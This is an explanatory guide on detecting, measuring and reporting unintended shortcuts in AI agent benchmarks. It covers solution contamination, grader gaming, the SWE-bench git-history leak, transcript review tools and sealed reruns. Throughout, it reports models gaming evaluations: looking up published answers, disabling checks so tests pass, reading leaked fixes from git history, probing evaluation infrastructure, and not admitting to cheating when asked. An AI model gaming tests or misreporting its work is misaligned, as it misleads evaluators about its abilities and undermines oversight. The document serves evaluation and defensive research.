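# Reporting unintended shortcuts in public AI benchmarks

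## What counts as an unintended shortcut in a benchmark?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare AI systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and other people treat those scores as evidence of what the model can do. The scores are good evidence only if the model earned them by doing the tasks. An unintended shortcut is a way to get credit on a task without showing the ability the task was meant to test. For example, someone may have left the answer in a file, or the scoring program may accept work that does not complete the task. A researcher who finds a possible shortcut has to decide how to check it, whom to tell, what to publish, and what should happen to scores already published. But the researcher first has to establish whether it is a shortcut, because several other faults look similar.

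### One task from start to finish

Most known cases from 2025 and 2026 come from benchmarks for agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. In Harbor, a framework for running such benchmarks, a task is a folder of files. Harbor's *Overview* lists a written instruction, a specification of the computing environment, a test script and a reference solution.

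SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The harness is the software that sets up each task, runs the agent and collects its work. For each task, it builds an isolated copy of the project as it stood before anyone fixed the problem, then gives the agent the text of the bug report. The agent reads files, runs commands and edits code, and everything it read, wrote and ran is recorded in the transcript. The grader, which is the part of the benchmark that decides whether the agent solved the task, is the project's own test suite. A solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Each attempt receives a number, and the harness combines the numbers from all the tasks into the raw score. Because the same agent can pass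 a task on one attempt and fail it on another, evaluators often run each task several times.

The model does not do this alone. Whoever submits it to the benchmark wraps it in a scaffold, their own software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory, and the score belongs to the model and the scaffold together. (Anthropic also calls the scaffold an "agent harness", so it pays to check which side of the arrangement a writer means by "harness".)

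The grader in this example checks only the final state of the code, so it gives the same mark to a repair the agent worked out and one it copied.

### Reaching the answer, or satisfying the scorer

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, searched its own past transcripts for cases where an agent had succeeded through an unintended shortcut. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the work for CAISI, sorted these cases into two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that reveals the solution. In grader gaming, the agent exploits a gap in the scoring to get a high score for work that does not accomplish the task.

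Contamination is easy to see in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions. Each puzzle hides a secret string, the "flag", and people often post walkthroughs after a competition ends. CAISI found a transcript in which OpenAI's GPT-5 searched a walkthrough for the flag and submitted the correct string without breaking into anything. CAISI's example of grader gaming is a SWE-bench Verified task about an internal check that failed when certain keys and values overlapped. The fix suggested in the bug report was to remove the duplicates. OpenAI's o4-mini instead disabled the check, so the tests passed even though the duplicates remained.

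*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a finer classification, sorting benchmark flaws into eight classes by cause. Answers shipped with the test lead to contamination, while weak string matching and gaps in the evaluation logic allow grader gaming. Some of these flaws, such as giving the agent more permissions than it needs, may do no harm until they combine with another flaw. A flaw therefore counts as a shortcut only once someone has shown that it leads to credit.

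An attempted shortcut counts as a shortcut pass only if the grader scored it as a success. CAISI saw models repeatedly guess at flags on Cybench without ever being right. On SWE-bench Verified, it saw them edit test files that the harness restores before grading. These attempts may be worth knowing about, but they did not raise the models' scores.

CAISI's definition does not depend on what the model understood. According to CAISI's *Background*, the validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of the model's own intent. Nobody therefore has to establish what o4-mini understood or intended, but somebody does have to find out what the evaluator intended, which evaluators have not always written down.

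### Faults that resemble shortcuts

A model can also score well because its training data included the answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reproduces an example from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model reasoned incorrectly through a counting problem, arrived at the sum 27,903 + 32,768, and gave the result as 237. That is the correct answer to the problem, but the sum is 60,671. Anthropic then found rephrased AIME questions and official solutions in the training data that its filters had missed.

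CAISI treats memorised answers separately from shortcuts, though a broad definition could cover both because the model gets credit without showing the ability. It points out that an agent can look up an answer during a run even when the benchmark is newer than the model. The remedies also differ. A lookup leaves a trace in the transcript, and the maintainers (the people who publish and repair the benchmark) can block the route and run the tasks again. Changing the harness doesn't remove a memorised answer from the model.

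Some faults lower scores. In May 2026 the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, repaired 28 of its 89 tasks. In one of them, Terminal-Bench (2026) reports, the instructions specified a PostgreSQL query but the tests expected Spark SQL, a different dialect, so an agent could fail by following the instructions. Other tasks had broken because something on the internet had changed, or because they allowed too little computing power for a valid approach to finish. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found scores up to 12 percentage points higher after the repairs, with the ranking of 19 agents almost unchanged. A poorly designed test can reject good work, accept bad work, or do both. The first error lowers scores and the second raises them, so a researcher who reports "broken tests" without saying which error they make leaves out how they affect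 the score.

In other cases, the submitter's scaffold gives the agent the answers, so the agent never has to look for them. Terminal-Bench describes two such cases. OB-1, an agent from a company called OpenBlock, had encrypted solutions inside its program file. Pilot, from QuantFlow, uploaded the test folder for each task as part of its setup. Repairing the tasks would not have helped much, because the fault was in the submissions.

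### "Reward hacking" and "cheating"

Terminal-Bench's maintainers distinguish reward hacking by a model from cheating by a submitter. A model reward hacks when it exploits a loophole to pass a task without the capability the task should measure, and they score that attempt zero. A submitter cheats by altering the benchmark to favour their own agent or by giving the agent information about specific tasks, and the maintainers remove the whole submission. Wang and colleagues draw nearly the same line. Their auditing tool must find exploits using a default or minimal agent, because they regard an agent with built-in tricks as cheating.

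Terminal-Bench's definition of cheating does not require a bad motive. QuantFlow said that the test folders were accidentally left over from its own testing code, and the maintainers invited it to resubmit. OpenBlock had changed the time limits in an earlier submission and said it did not know that this counted as cheating. It later apologised publicly for the encrypted solutions. All three episodes count as cheating under the definition, but the word ordinarily implies dishonesty, and most people who see it next to a company's name will not look up the definition. Hamin and Edelman also use "evaluation cheating" for the behaviour of models, so "X's agent cheated" can mean that a model looked something up or that a firm rigged its entry. Naming the actor and the act in a report ("the agent downloaded a solution during the run", "the scaffold contained the test files") is fairer to the people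 concerned and helps the maintainers know where to look.

Some cases involve both cheating and reward hacking. The agent ForgeCode begins each task by writing itself a file of notes, and in several attempts it fetched a solution from the web and put it in the notes. Terminal-Bench's maintainers list this as cheating, but they rescored those attempts to zero, which is how they treat reward hacking. The mixed treatment is understandable, since the note-taking step seems to be the company's design and the lookup seems to be the model's doing. Harbor's *rewardhackbench*, a collection of 1,000 recorded attempts for testing automated judges, has separate labels for harness-level cheating and task-level reward hacking. Where the harness leaked the answer, the scoring treats the leak as the root cause and ignores the other label. That seems right, since it makes little sense to blame a model for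 reading an answer it was given.

### Two borderline cases

Poolside, a company that trains coding models, found its own agents copying published solutions on several benchmarks. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe most of this as hacking, but they hesitate over one attempt at the Terminal-Bench task "path-tracing-reverse", which concerns path tracing, a way of rendering images by simulating rays of light. The agent searched for similar problems, found a small published renderer called smallpt on its author's website, and drew on it for ideas, though smallpt was not a direct copy of what the task asked for. Relating a new problem to a solved one is a large part of what software engineers do, and Adams and colleagues conclude that the attempt "cannot be dismissed as cheating outright".

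They also show a much clearer case of a shortcut from the same benchmark. An agent running GPT-5.4 was supposed to extract a player's moves from a video of the text game Zork, but it looked for them on a website for speedrunners. A list of those moves would be the answer to the task. Poolside tried out a prompt for another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, that forbids "online solutions or hints specific to this task", and this wording helps to separate the two cases. By that standard, reading smallpt was acceptable because nobody wrote it for the Terminal-Bench task. That judgment would be less certain if the borrowed part made up nearly all of the work.

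The other case depends on the wording of a policy. In Sierra's τ²-bench, the agent plays a customer service worker and a second model plays the customer. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy reservations, and the benchmark scores a refusal as correct. Claude Opus 4.5 found two ways around this, according to Anthropic's system card. One was to cancel the reservation and make a new one, which the model reasoned was not a "modification". The other was to upgrade the customer to a better cabin, as the policy allowed, and then change the flight, which was permitted in that cabin.

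Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, calls the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)". The system card is less approving. It describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions, and advises against using the airline section to compare models. Anthropic is judging its own model, which had lost points.

Strictly, this was not a shortcut, because the grader marked it as a failure and gave it no credit. It is more like the PostgreSQL task. But the same actions could have been a shortcut under a different grader. If the grader had checked only whether the customer got the new flight, the upgrade would have passed, and someone would have had to decide whether the agent had shown the ability being tested, which is to serve customers while following the company's rules. The best evidence on that point is that the model stopped looking for a path to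 a modification when Anthropic reworded the policy to say that it meant to prevent any such path, which shows that the model could follow the rule once it was written down.

The airline tasks had other faults. *SABER* (2025), an audit of the original τ-bench, reports contradictory booking policies in them and supplies a cleaned version. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench lists known faults in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87.8% on a corrected τ²-bench airline section that Anthropic prepared, compared with 67.9% or 70.1% on the original section (the system card gives both figures). The corrections covered more than the loopholes, so the difference does not measure the effect of the loopholes alone. When Sierra later released *𝜏³-Bench*, it included outside fixes, several of them from Anthropic.

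### A working test

These cases suggest three questions to ask of any suspicious success.

1. What do the maintainers say the benchmark measures, and did the attempt show that ability?
2. Do the written rules allow the route?
3. Would the same route be open to someone doing this work for real, and would it get the work done?

Written rules are the easiest standard to check, but they don't always identify shortcuts correctly. When GPT-5 looked up its flag on Cybench, CAISI's prompt had not prohibited this, as CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges. It was still a shortcut, because a Cybench score is supposed to reflect hacking skill. Rules can also forbid methods that aren't shortcuts. In CVE-Bench, where the agent must attack a server through a particular known vulnerability, CAISI's old prompt barred looking up "any additional information" about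 the vulnerability. Human researchers would often download the program's source code and study it, and CAISI thought it reasonable for a model to do the same. It rewrote the rule to allow this but forbid published analyses and exploit code.

The question about real use identifies routes to a solution that exist only because the task recreates a past event. An agent on SWE-bench Verified could sometimes copy a bug fix from a later version of the project, found on the web or in history left in the project's files. A programmer fixing a bug today has no later version to copy from. *BAITBENCH* (2026) applies the same idea in an experiment. Its tasks use tables of data with a shortcut planted in the public portion but not in the held-out portion. If an agent's gains are smaller on the held-out portion, the difference is evidence of how much it relied on the shortcut.

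Real use alone cannot settle the matter. On CVE-Bench, several models passed tasks without using the intended vulnerability, in one case by flooding the server with data until it stopped responding. Real attackers do that too, but CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit the vulnerability named in the task, and flooding the server is no evidence of that, so the first question has to outweigh the third. With smallpt, the real-world answer is clearly yes, but we still have to judge how much of the tested work the agent did itself. With the airline upgrade, the written policy allowed each step, and only Sierra can say what it meant the policy to test.

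Sometimes a benchmark's documentation leaves even basic test conditions unclear. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI had found no clear preferred setting in the documentation, and discovered the difference by reading the other evaluators' transcripts.

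## How can a researcher tell whether scores depend on the shortcut?

To say that scores depend on a shortcut is to make three claims, and each needs different evidence.

1. The flaw exists. A reproduction proves this: someone takes the shortcut on purpose and the grader gives credit.
2. Models use the flaw unprompted. Transcripts of ordinary runs can prove this.
3. The flaw has inflated published scores. The best evidence is a sealed rerun, which means running the same tasks again with the shortcut closed.

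One Terminal-Bench task shows why it matters to separate three claims: that a shortcut exists, that a model tried it, and that it raised the score. The task calls for a program that outputs a single digit, so a program that always prints the same digit has a 10% chance of passing. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) describe a transcript in which GPT-5.4 tried this unprompted and failed, so the shortcut did not raise the score in that run.

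### Reproducing the flaw

A reproduction should use the published version of the benchmark with an unmodified harness, because the harness may already block a shortcut that looks possible from the code. For example, someone who had read only the task files of SWE-bench Verified could have reported the editable tests as a serious flaw, although the harness restores them. It also helps to run two controls, the reference solution, which should pass, and an empty submission, which should fail. If the empty submission passes, the grader may be accepting any submission, which is a simpler fault to report.

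A person taking a shortcut on purpose doesn't show what models do on their own, and neither does an exploit found by an auditing tool such as BenchJack.

Experiments suggest that models will often take a shortcut they come across. In *BAITBENCH*, which plants shortcuts in its own tasks, judges classed 57.1% of runs by seven agents as reward hacking, and a prompt about validity lowered that by only 6.2 percentage points. CAISI describes work by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, who built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks to measure cheating and found that some leading models cheated on a majority of them. These results are a good reason to suspect that models have used a newly found flaw. But a researcher can't infer the rate for a different benchmark from them, because the shortcut there may be much harder to find, so the researcher still has to look at the transcripts.

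### How CAISI reviewed its transcripts

CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it built a tool to review them on Inspect, the open-source framework it uses to run evaluations. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the design.

The first step was a rubric for each benchmark that listed the known cheating risks, with examples of what should and should not count, and an "other" category for anything new. Reviewers could separately mark cases where cheating led directly to a successful solution. Without that mark, a tally would mix passes that came from a shortcut with failed attempts.

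Three AI models then reviewed each transcript independently. CAISI also gave them the grader's score and the intended solution, both of which a transcript may lack. For SWE-bench Verified the solution was the project's actual fix, and for Cybench it was a write-up and a working reference attack. CAISI added the score because the reviewers were struggling to tell whether the agent had passed. It added the solutions because they kept raising false alarms, particularly on hacking puzzles, where the flag can be hidden in many places and a legitimate route to it can look strange. The reviewers' reliability "improved significantly" once they had the intended solutions.

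Each reviewer gave a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. The tool averaged the scores, and CAISI's published results use detections that averaged 5 or more.

While developing the tool, CAISI's staff read what it flagged and revised the rubric. They paid particular attention to cases where the reviewers disagreed, since disagreement often meant that a rule was unclear. They deliberately began with "overzealous" reviewers, which might flag every internet search, or every successful solution that differed from the expected one. This makes sense when the behaviour is rare, because a false alarm takes only some time to read, whereas nobody goes back to look for a kind of cheating that the tool never flagged. Later, CAISI's staff checked by hand every successful case that they reported.

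*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by evaluators from several institutions, including CAISI, recommends making the reviewing model cite the passage it relies on, because such models sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. It also recommends validating the whole setup again whenever the reviewing model changes. For researchers who want to start by hand, it suggests looking at successful runs with suspiciously few steps, and at cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones.

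### What CAISI found

The table combines CAISI's detailed counts with the percentages that Hamin and Edelman give as lower bounds in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Shortcut passes found | Share of all transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 (flags or walkthroughs found online) | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | o3: 2 (read a newer version of the code) | 0.1% |
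| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | o4-mini: 5 (satisfied the tests without a general repair) | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | 15 | Several models (affected the server without the intended vulnerability) | 4.8% |

These low percentages are averages over all the models, and reporting only the average can hide a larger effect on one model. On SWE-bench Verified, five models each tried 498 tasks once, and there were five cases in the 2,490 transcripts, or 0.2%. All five came from o4-mini. They made up 1% of its attempts and raised its raw score by one percentage point, but did not affect the other models' scores.

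On CVE-Bench, the cases were concentrated in a few tasks, where several models found the same loopholes. When a benchmark has only 15 tasks, each is worth almost seven percentage points, so one bad task can affect the score a good deal.

CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases and that the results are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". It had collected the transcripts for other purposes, and the models and number of attempts varied between benchmarks. A model with no entry in the table may have used shortcuts less often than the others, had fewer chances to use them, or used them without the tool detecting it.

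### Attempts and successes

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it tested in its cyber evaluations attempted to cheat. These evaluations are flag-finding tasks like Cybench's, with set rules. Common attempts included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates for the five models, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475).

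All of these are rates of attempts. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to its knowledge no model has successfully cheated undetected in any result it has reported. The finding therefore gives no direct reason to lower AISI's published scores. In the most dramatic attempt, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. AISI had misconfigured that task, so the model could not have passed it honestly.

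Models can try a shortcut far more often than they succeed with it. CAISI saw all 14 models in one comparison guess unsuccessfully at Cybench flags, and some guessed in a majority of their attempts. Counting those guesses as "cheating" would have given a total far larger than the four passes on the same benchmark that did use a shortcut.

AISI's experiments also showed that reviewers can't save work by asking the model whether it cheated. Models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more help. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 left no reasoning trace in 87% of its cheating cases, because the model controls when it reasons in writing. Reviewers therefore have to judge the commands the agent ran and their output.

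### Why a first count is provisional

Stein and colleagues (2026) instead used Meerkat, a tool that searches across many transcripts at once. This makes sense because a web address that looks harmless in one transcript looks more suspicious when it appears just before the answer in six. Among 464 successful Cybench runs, Meerkat found 16 (3.4%) in which the agent had used public write-ups.

That is more than ten times CAISI's 0.3%, but the two figures have different denominators. CAISI divided by all its Cybench transcripts, including the failures, while Stein and colleagues divided by the successes. For example, if agents had passed a quarter of the tasks, this alone would make the second figure four times the first. The runs were also different. Meerkat may still be the better detector, but we can't tell from these percentages.

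Stein and colleagues also counted cases in which an agent had used a project's git history, the record of changes stored with its code. They first found 17, then lowered the number after further auditing. Such cases are easy to overcount because an agent can look at the history without finding the answer in it. CAISI found runs in which Claude Opus 4 had viewed changes made after the bug report, but in none of them had it seen the repair for the bug it was working on.

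The number of detected cases can also rise. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Within weeks, an improved detector had found three cases that the original detector missed on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, and the score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%.

A researcher should label a first count as provisional, give its date, and state how many of the cases a person has checked. This matters most when the report names a company or a model, because people will keep repeating the first number long after someone corrects it.

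### How much did the reviewer miss?

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer works. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Recall is the share of the real cases that it flags. Together they allow an estimate of the true total:

true cases ≈ flagged cases × precision ÷ recall

Suppose a reviewer flags 60 passes as shortcuts, with 90% precision and 80% recall. About 54 of the flags are correct. Those 54 are 80% of the real cases, so the total is 54 ÷ 0.8, or about 67. About 13 shortcut passes are therefore still counted as legitimate, and the formula can't identify them.

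Real reviewers can do much worse than this. Mohl and colleagues compared two reviewing models with human graders on whether a transcript showed improper access to the answer. Recall was 70% for GPT-5.4 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The published figures imply a precision of about 39% for GPT-5.4 and 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so most of GPT-5.4's flags were wrong. Counting a transcript as flagged when either model flagged it raised recall only to 75%. On CVE-Bench, the models flagged almost everything, probably because the tasks involve looking for information that someone meant to keep hidden.

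Mohl and colleagues did find real problems, though. In one task from CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research, the agent was supposed to run three scripts and read two labels off the resulting graph, but it found the labels written in the plotting script. As far as the researchers know, nobody had reported this weakness in CORE-Bench before.

Recall is harder to measure than precision because it depends on cases that the reviewer did not flag. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, built a detector for medical questions whose answers an agent had found on the web. On one dataset, they compared it with a full set of human labels and got 100% precision and 83.3% recall. On a larger dataset, people checked only the flagged cases, which gave a precision of 94.85% but no recall figure.

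Dubois and colleagues therefore advise sampling unflagged transcripts as well as flagged ones, and ideally hiding the tool's decisions from the human raters. Even then, the estimate can be imprecise when real cases are rare. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4's recall of 0.70 was 0.58 to 0.84. If the recall in the worked example were that uncertain, the true total could be from 64 to 93.

Finding no violations in a small sample is also weak evidence. Suppose 5% of transcripts contain a violation, and a human reader notices 80% of those. Each transcript then has a 4% chance of containing a violation that the reader notices, so the chance of finding none in 75 transcripts is 0.96 to the power of 75, or about 5%. This is why Mohl and colleagues say at least about 75 human-graded transcripts are needed to rule out a rate of 5% or more. At a rate of 0.3%, the figure for Cybench in CAISI's table, the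 same reader would need to read roughly 1,250 transcripts.

### The sealed rerun

Even a perfect count of shortcut passes would not show how much they inflated the score, because an agent that looked up an answer might have been able to work it out. Anthropic tested this on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. Its improved detector flagged 11 answers from a multi-agent version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those 11 problems, and the agents still got 8 right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, a drop of 0.24 points. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points.

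Relabelling old runs therefore gives a range that probably contains the sealed score. The range was too narrow to matter much on BrowseComp, but it can be very wide. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the length of the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement.

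A good sealed rerun closes the shortcut and changes nothing else. This is hard when the shortcut depends on internet access. In the medical study, Wang and colleagues also ran their main agent with web search switched off, and its score on one benchmark, MedMCQA, fell from 87.34% to 72.47%. The full 15-point drop shouldn't be counted as inflation, because the agent lost access to ordinary medical information as well as the leaked answers. Blocking the specific pages that hold the answers, as Anthropic did, is a fairer test.

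Comparing runs that met a leak with runs that didn't is a poor substitute for a rerun, because the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty. The medical study also made this comparison. On MedQA, the agent scored lower on questions where its search had turned up benchmark-related pages (88.03%, against 92.78% on the rest). On a set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it scored higher (29.17%, against 20.78%). Leaks presumably don't make agents worse at medicine, so it is more likely that the groups differed in difficulty, perhaps because agents search longer when a question is hard. The study's estimate that leaks inflate scores by up to 4% depends on the assumption that the groups are comparable.

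Chance can also lower the score in a rerun, including Anthropic's. If an agent can solve each of 11 problems 80% of the time without the shortcut, and someone reruns only the ones it got right, it will lose about two of them by chance. Some of the three answers that Anthropic's model lost may have been lost this way. A researcher can account for chance by rerunning all the tasks several times each, with the shortcut open and with it closed, and comparing the averages. The extra runs would not have been worthwhile for a difference of 0.24 points, but they would be for testing a claim that a leading score is mostly due to a shortcut.

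Someone should then review the new transcripts, because agents can turn to another shortcut when one is removed. When Adams and colleagues removed git history, their agents looked for the same fixes on GitHub.

Outsiders often can't do any of this for a published score, because they don't have the submitter's scaffold or can't afford the runs. They can still review the original transcripts if the submitter has released them. CAISI points out that the SWE-bench repository hosts the records of leaderboard submissions, so anyone can search them for shortcut passes. Without transcripts or a rerun, a researcher can fairly claim only that the flaw exists and could have affected the score.

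## What happened when the git history shortcut in SWE-bench was reported?

The git history shortcut in SWE-bench was warned about, reported and fixed in public, and much of the aftermath was public too. SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, including the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. For a long time, the agent's copy of the project also contained the developers' later solution to the task.

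### How the fix got into the task

Git is the program that most software projects use to track changes, and it stores each saved version of a project as a "commit". To set up a task, the SWE-bench scripts copied a whole project from GitHub with all its commits, returned the files to the version just before the repair, and removed the link to GitHub. The later commits were still in the copy. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that returning to an earlier version changes only what git's labels point to, and that the later commits stay in storage until git clears them out. An agent could therefore read the repair with ordinary git commands and no internet connection.

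*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) calls this kind of leak "structural", because a benchmark that includes a project's full history also includes the fix. In the study, an agent working on a security bug decided to look for the original fix before editing any code, and found it with a single search for the issue number.

Deleting the whole history would close the shortcut, and the same study's harness normally does so. But developers often read old commits to find out why code looks the way it does, and an agent can legitimately do the same. Keeping the earlier commits and removing only the later ones is more realistic but easier to get wrong. It can also leave an answer in the history, because if a bug was fixed once and then came back, an old commit may show how to fix it.

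### The warning, the report and the fix

In July 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published a post about making SWE-bench's images smaller. An image is a packaged copy of the environment in which a task runs. In a side note, the post said that the later git history might still be reachable and that a model could use it to cheat. It described this as unlikely to be a problem yet, but said it could become one with future models.

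Epoch AI left the history in its own images because it wanted them to match what the official scripts would build. That was reasonable, since scores from altered images might not be comparable with anyone else's. As a result, a second public collection, of 2,290 images, had the same flaw.

In September 2025 Jacob Kahn, a researcher at Meta, opened issue 465 on SWE-bench's public GitHub page, titled "Repo State Loopholes During Agentic Evaluation". He included examples from real runs. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 worked out that the bug had already been fixed in later versions of pytest, a Python testing tool, and set out to apply the same fix. Epoch AI's post had argued that the shortcut probably existed. Kahn's examples showed models using it unprompted, which is much harder to put off addressing.

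The maintainers accepted the report and called the flaw a bug. They had believed that their existing code for hiding later history was sufficient. They soon merged a fix in pull request 471 (a proposed change to the project's code) and began replacing the images. In early 2026 they cleaned up further with pull request 533. Members of the team said they had read many transcripts without noticing the problem, and that only recent models seemed to use the loophole. If so, the "future models" in Epoch AI's warning appeared within about two months of it, or already existed at the time. The team also said it was building a website where anyone could browse the transcripts, so that more people would look for problems.

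### How many runs did it affect?

One maintainer wrote in an online discussion that the flaw affected only "a tiny fraction of existing agents", in very few of their runs, and that the overall trends were unchanged. Another participant objected. The team's comment in the issue thread had described only "a quick preliminary search" and said there was no automatic way to check existing transcripts.

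The objection was fair, because a quick search can find some runs that used a shortcut but can't put an upper limit on how many did. The participant who raised it also thought the effect was probably small, and disagreed mainly with how confidently the maintainer had stated its size.

Later checks suggest that the maintainer was about right for the models of 2025. CAISI's transcript review and the count by Stein and colleagues each found fewer than 20 cases. Neither check fully audited the leaderboard as it stood in September 2025, so "tiny" describes the known cases well but is less certain as a description of all cases.

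The claim was much less reliable as a forecast. By mid-2026, researchers were finding that scores fell by several percentage points when they removed later git history from benchmarks with the same flaw.

### The same flaw in other benchmarks

The maintainers' fix could correct only the images they published from then on, not copies people had already downloaded or other benchmarks whose tasks had been prepared in the same way.

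Some people who made copies avoided the problem. LogicStar, which published its own smaller set of SWE-bench images, wrote on 26 September 2025 that it had rejected the simplest way of building them because it would leave later commits in the history. Agents had already used such commits to cheat. Others missed the problem, and the model IQuest-Coder's developers had to correct a published score after running the benchmark on old images.

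SWE-Bench Pro had the same flaw from the start. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, designed it as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, with 731 public tasks from 11 projects. GitHub user joe-needham reported "Repo state leakage" in the benchmark in 2025 (issue 7), and Connor Adams reported it again in 2026 (issue 93). After Poolside found its own agents using the history, Adams and colleagues contacted Scale AI and Harbor with proposed fixes. Gui notes that people have also documented the shortcut on Terminal-Bench and on Multi-SWE-bench, which covers several programming languages.

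After the first report on SWE-Bench Pro, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found the later commits still present in the public containers. It compared models' scores in those containers with their scores in otherwise identical containers without the later commits. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.45% to 50.58%. Scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by about half as much, and the other models' scores changed little or not at all.

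The fix missed SWE-bench Multilingual, a related set of 300 tasks in nine other programming languages. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Claw-SWE-Bench* that the code they used to build the images removed later commits only from Python projects. For the other projects, it removed just the link to GitHub, as the original SWE-bench scripts had done. They ran eight models with the same scaffold before and after removing the later commits themselves.

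| Benchmark | Model | Change after removing later history (percentage points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.7 | −8.0 | Zheng and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Kimi 2.6 | −5.0 | Zheng and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Qwen 3.6-flash | −2.0 | Zheng and colleagues |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | −6.87 | *Dissecting model behavior* |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3.66 | *Dissecting model behavior* |
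| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | −3.32 | *Dissecting model behavior* |

These are close to the sealed rerun that the previous section recommended, since the only intended change was to the history. The smaller differences could still be chance, because Zheng and colleagues ran each model once per condition, and two percentage points on 300 tasks is only six tasks. The overall pattern is harder to explain by chance. None of the eight models scored higher after the clean-up, which would happen about once in 256 tries if rises and falls were equally likely.

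The SWE-Bench Pro comparison also shows why searching transcripts for one obvious action can undercount use of the shortcut. Claude Opus 4.6 opened the commit containing the repair in 4.67% of tasks, but its score fell by 6.87 points. Some of the gap may be chance, and some may come from runs in which the model saw the repair another way, such as in a longer listing of changes.

Claude models come up repeatedly in these accounts. Datacurve, a company that produces coding data, published a report on them in May 2026. According to AI Engineer's summary of a 2026 conference talk, the speaker, Shi, described Claude as particularly attentive to answers left in a project's history. The table is consistent with that description, since a Claude Opus model had the largest drop on each benchmark. Kimi and GPT models lost points too, so the table doesn't show that the habit is unique to Claude.

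### Private fixes and old images

While the public images still had the flaw, many evaluators fixed it themselves in different ways. Cursor, which makes a code editor, deleted the history before each run and restored it only for scoring. Zheng and colleagues deleted only the later part of the history. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a ban on two commands for reading history. Where a scaffold could not enforce the ban, the researchers searched the transcript afterwards and marked a successful run as failed if it contained either command.

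The last rule is easy to apply, but it penalizes an agent that looked up an old commit for a legitimate reason, and it misses an agent that reached the later commits with another command. Two scores labelled "SWE-Bench Pro" may come from tests with full, partial or no git history, so readers can't tell which test the model took if a paper gives only the benchmark's name.

Old images also stay in use because people need them to reproduce old scores. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reports that all 275 of the original SWE-Bench Pro images its researchers had saved were unchanged on the public registry on 7 October 2026. By then, Scale AI had released a second version of the benchmark with new images, but its documentation kept the old ones "for reproducing v1 numbers". Anyone who uses the old images to evaluate a new model should first check what is in the git history, and report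 which images they used.

### Two repairs of SWE-Bench Pro

Two groups published repaired versions of SWE-Bench Pro in the autumn of 2026. Both blocked more than the git history, because an agent that can't find the bug fix in the project's files can often find it on GitHub.

SWE-Bench Pro Verified removes leftover git data, hides test files, blocks a list of websites that host code, and revises 102 tasks that people had reported as faulty. With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. Blocking a leak shouldn't help a model solve anything, so most of those 15 changes probably reflect ordinary variation between runs, which should also turn about as many passes into failures. The remaining 170 or so lost passes seem to have depended on access the model no longer had. Some of that access may have been legitimate, such as reading documentation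 on a blocked site.

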